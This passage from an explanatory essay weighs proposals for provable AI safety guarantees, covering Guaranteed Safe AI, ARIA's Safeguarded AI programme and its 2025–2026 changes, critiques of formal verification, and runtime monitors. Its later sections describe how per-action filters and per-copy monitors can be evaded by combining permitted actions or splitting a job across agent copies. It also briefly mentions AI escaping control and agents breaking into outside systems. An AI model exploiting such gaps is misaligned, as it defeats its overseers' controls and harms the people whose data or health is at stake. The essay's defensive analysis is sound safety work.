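Dalrymple and colleagues also make the most developed case for guarantees. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who helped create the Reluplex verifier. They argue that a rule relating inputs to outputs is often too weak, and that engineers should verify a rule relating inputs to *outcomes*. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

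- A world model calculates what would happen in the world after each output, and how uncertain that prediction is.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

If engineers are unsure which model is right, they can use a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and require

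$$P_M[\text{specification violated}] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } M \text{ in } \mathcal{M}.$$

The network can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before the system acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained black-box simulators, such as LeCun's design, are near the bottom. Causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine several kinds, such as a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

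Human behaviour is too complicated to predict accurately with a model that people can also understand. The paper's solution is to specify a set of possible behaviours and make the verifier cover all of them. This can limit the system's performance. Suppose a pedestrian may step towards the road at any moment at up to 3 m/s. A car travelling at $v$ m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² takes $v/5$ seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian can move $3v/5$ metres. If people are walking 2 m from the car's path, and the car must always be able to stop before any of them could reach that path, it can travel at no more than 3.3 m/s, or 12 km/h. The designer could allow higher speeds by assuming that pedestrians look before they cross, but the guarantee would then not cover a child who chases a ball into the road without looking.

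Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee further. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 0.1% error rate per step, even a perfect proof over 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. This is LeCun's formula applied to errors in the model instead of in tokens. The true chance of safety may be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm.

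Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and using a world model makes them explicit.

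The reply about dangerous plans is the weakest. It may apply to an AI that deliberately escapes human control, but a chatbot can recommend the wrong drug without predicting anything accurately. Even against a deliberate attacker, a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, because the attacker needs only one.

The paper's examples show how much the specification matters. For a self-driving car, the paper proposes a ranked list of formal rules, with a smaller set for a backup system to maintain when conditions fall outside the model. For a medical agent, the specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model covers the human body and its environment. A verifier could use the car's rules once someone had written them out, but nobody has yet turned the medical goal into a formula.

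### What became of Safeguarded AI

In 2024, Dalrymple began testing these ideas as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

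The programme has since changed direction. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explains why ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this work. General-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that team into software tools for modelling and proof.

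According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but continued the first. That second round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, on the same page, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will focus first on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

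According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of the theory projects had closed by late September 2026, others were still active, and ARIA was accepting proposals for verified security software. One applied team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA does not appear to have announced a safety-critical controller in service with the kind of guarantee the original plan described.

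This is only weak evidence against guarantees, because ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and doesn't report that its proofs failed. But ARIA will now test the claim about physical systems less than it had planned. Software is also an easier place to start. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs have taken so much human effort that they rarely extended to large systems. ARIA hopes AI agents can change this. Ammann adds that as agents take over the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will still have to check.

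### What the objections defeat

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for systems with learned components, because networks are too large to verify, developers lack full specifications for them, and open environments are uncertain. They conclude that a deterministic guarantee, which rules out every failure, is infeasible in practice.

The argument about size has weakened since 2023, when methods based on approximate bounds were reported to handle networks of up to 10,000 hidden neurons. By 2026, verifiers could prove narrow properties of the much larger VGG-16. The other two reasons still apply to a task such as recognising pedestrians. They don't apply to the limit on the steering angle, which the code enforces in any environment. However, an icy road can make the permitted angles unsafe.

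Bensalem and colleagues do not reject guarantees altogether. They propose a monitor that groups a network's past decisions into boxes of similar cases and marks each box as good or bad. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls in a good box and rejects it if it falls in a bad one. The aim is a statement of the form

$$P[\text{error rate} \le \epsilon] > 1-\delta,$$

for small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, under the distribution of cases that the system meets in use. They leave the full derivation to future work. As they note, a monitor could make any network safe by rejecting everything, so the guarantee also has to leave the network useful. Their case is therefore against deterministic guarantees in open environments. It leaves probabilistic ones standing, with the usual difficulties over rare failures and distribution shift.

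Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is a broader critique of Guaranteed Safe AI and of a related proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of internal bugs, but this did not rule out problems with parachutes or faulty transistors. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and about half of all such missions have failed. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

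This shows that a proof about code is not a proof about the mission. Dickson still expects verification to help make cars and drones safer and to be worthwhile for the code of powerful AI systems. He says most advocates believe proofs can guarantee a failure rate of zero, though Dalrymple and colleagues' looser definition allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dickson writes that claims about rough estimates of failure rates would be much more reasonable. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a number that depends on an imperfect model should be called a guarantee.

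Both sides compare AI with bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dickson says structural engineers' models provide estimates, not guarantees. He is right that "guarantee" is the wrong word, but a regulator would probably accept an estimate as reliable as those engineers now make for bridges. However, engineers have tested their models on a century of bridges, and nobody has comparable experience with models of how people respond to a chatbot.

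Dickson next argues that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model and that nobody could collect the data to set up the models. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful, he says, engineers would have to simulate a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

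A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Software could check each order against a list without a model of the body, but the guarantee would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list. Dickson's argument therefore rules out a guarantee that a system "never makes anything harmful", but not a guarantee that it "never makes anything on this list". It also rules out "never misinforms anyone", because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

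Better AI might close the gap, and Tegmark describes a small success in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned and wrote it as Python code, and Tegmark's team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He thinks this makes it reasonable to ban human-level AI that has no quantitative safety bounds. But addition already has an exact definition, so the team didn't have to solve the specification problem. Dickson had accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but he doubted that it would soon help with modelling and specification. Ammann's remark about where trust concentrates suggests that these are still the hard parts.

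Dickson's last objection applies to every guarantee, including the one for a clamp. A buyer who receives a valid proof still has to know that it describes the machine they received, with the same code and no hidden changes to the circuits. An ordinary user of a chatbot on a distant server has no way to check this. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Inspections, tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures can reduce the doubt. They make guarantees more expensive, but the objection doesn't show that guarantees are impossible.

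### Permitted actions that do harm together

Even when engineers can define harm precisely, a limit on each output can fail to prevent it. Suppose a hospital's software agent is allowed to dispense up to 1 gram of paracetamol per request. If it fills eight such requests for the same patient in a day, it can dispense 8 grams, twice the usual daily maximum for an adult, without breaking the limit. The designer can fix this by adding a counter that records how much each patient has received in the past 24 hours.

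Other combinations don't involve a total. The same agent may need to read patients' records and to post notices on the hospital's public website. Both actions are harmless alone, but reading a record and then posting its contents is a serious breach. Let $A$ be the set of permitted actions. A filter that checks each action separately allows every sequence in

$$A^n = A \times A \times \dots \times A.$$

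If a harmful sequence contains only actions from $A$, the filter can't block it without banning an action that the agent needs for legitimate work. Making the limit on each action more reliable doesn't help, because no action in the sequence breaks that limit.

The filter needs a memory. It could set a flag when the agent reads a record and block all posts until a person clears the flag. This filter is a shield whose state includes the agent's history as well as the physical situation. It gives a hard bound on this type of leak, but it also blocks harmless posts. Designers can add a rule like this for each combination of actions they think of, but 100 kinds of action give 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and $10^{20}$ sequences of ten, which are too many for people to review. To reject a harmful sequence that no one has listed, the system has to predict its consequences, which requires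 a world model.

The memory must also cover everything that contributes to the harm. If two pharmacies keep separate counters, a patient can collect the daily maximum from each. The same problem arises when an agent divides a job among copies of itself and each copy has its own monitor, because one copy can read the record and another can post it. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. The paracetamol's effects depend on the tablets the patient already has at home, which the hospital can't count. Agents that act over many steps have already caused harm. AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in a series of incidents in 2026, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

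### Guarantees with conditions attached

Defenders can accept many of these objections and still find guarantees useful. A proof that depends on stated assumptions gives engineers a list of what to monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example includes monitors that check whether the conditions in the world model still hold and, if not, take backup action in advance. Ammann's programme plans similar tools to compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and report anomalies. Engineers who have only a network's good test record may not know whether a new camera, a change in the weather or a different type of road should worry them.

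Under the formula for errors in the world model, an error rate of 0.1% per step gave a guaranteed 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. If a monitor catches 99% of those errors and the system reaches a safe state each time, only one step in 100,000 has an uncaught error, and the guaranteed chance rises to about 99%.

This works well for the car. The steering rule assumes the tyres can hold 4 m/s², and the car can estimate its grip from how the wheels respond. If the grip falls to 2 m/s², the software can halve $a$ in the formula and slow the car down, although it may detect a patch of ice only after the car has driven onto it.

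For medical advice, the critical assumption is that the classifier agrees with good doctors about what is harmful, and no instrument measures that during the conversation. A clinic could ask doctors to review one answer in every 100, which would reveal a rising error rate, but usually too late for patients who had already followed bad advice. Monitoring also covers only the assumptions that someone has written down, so if nobody listed "The patient is not taking another chatbot's advice at the same time", the monitoring won't detect when that stops being true.
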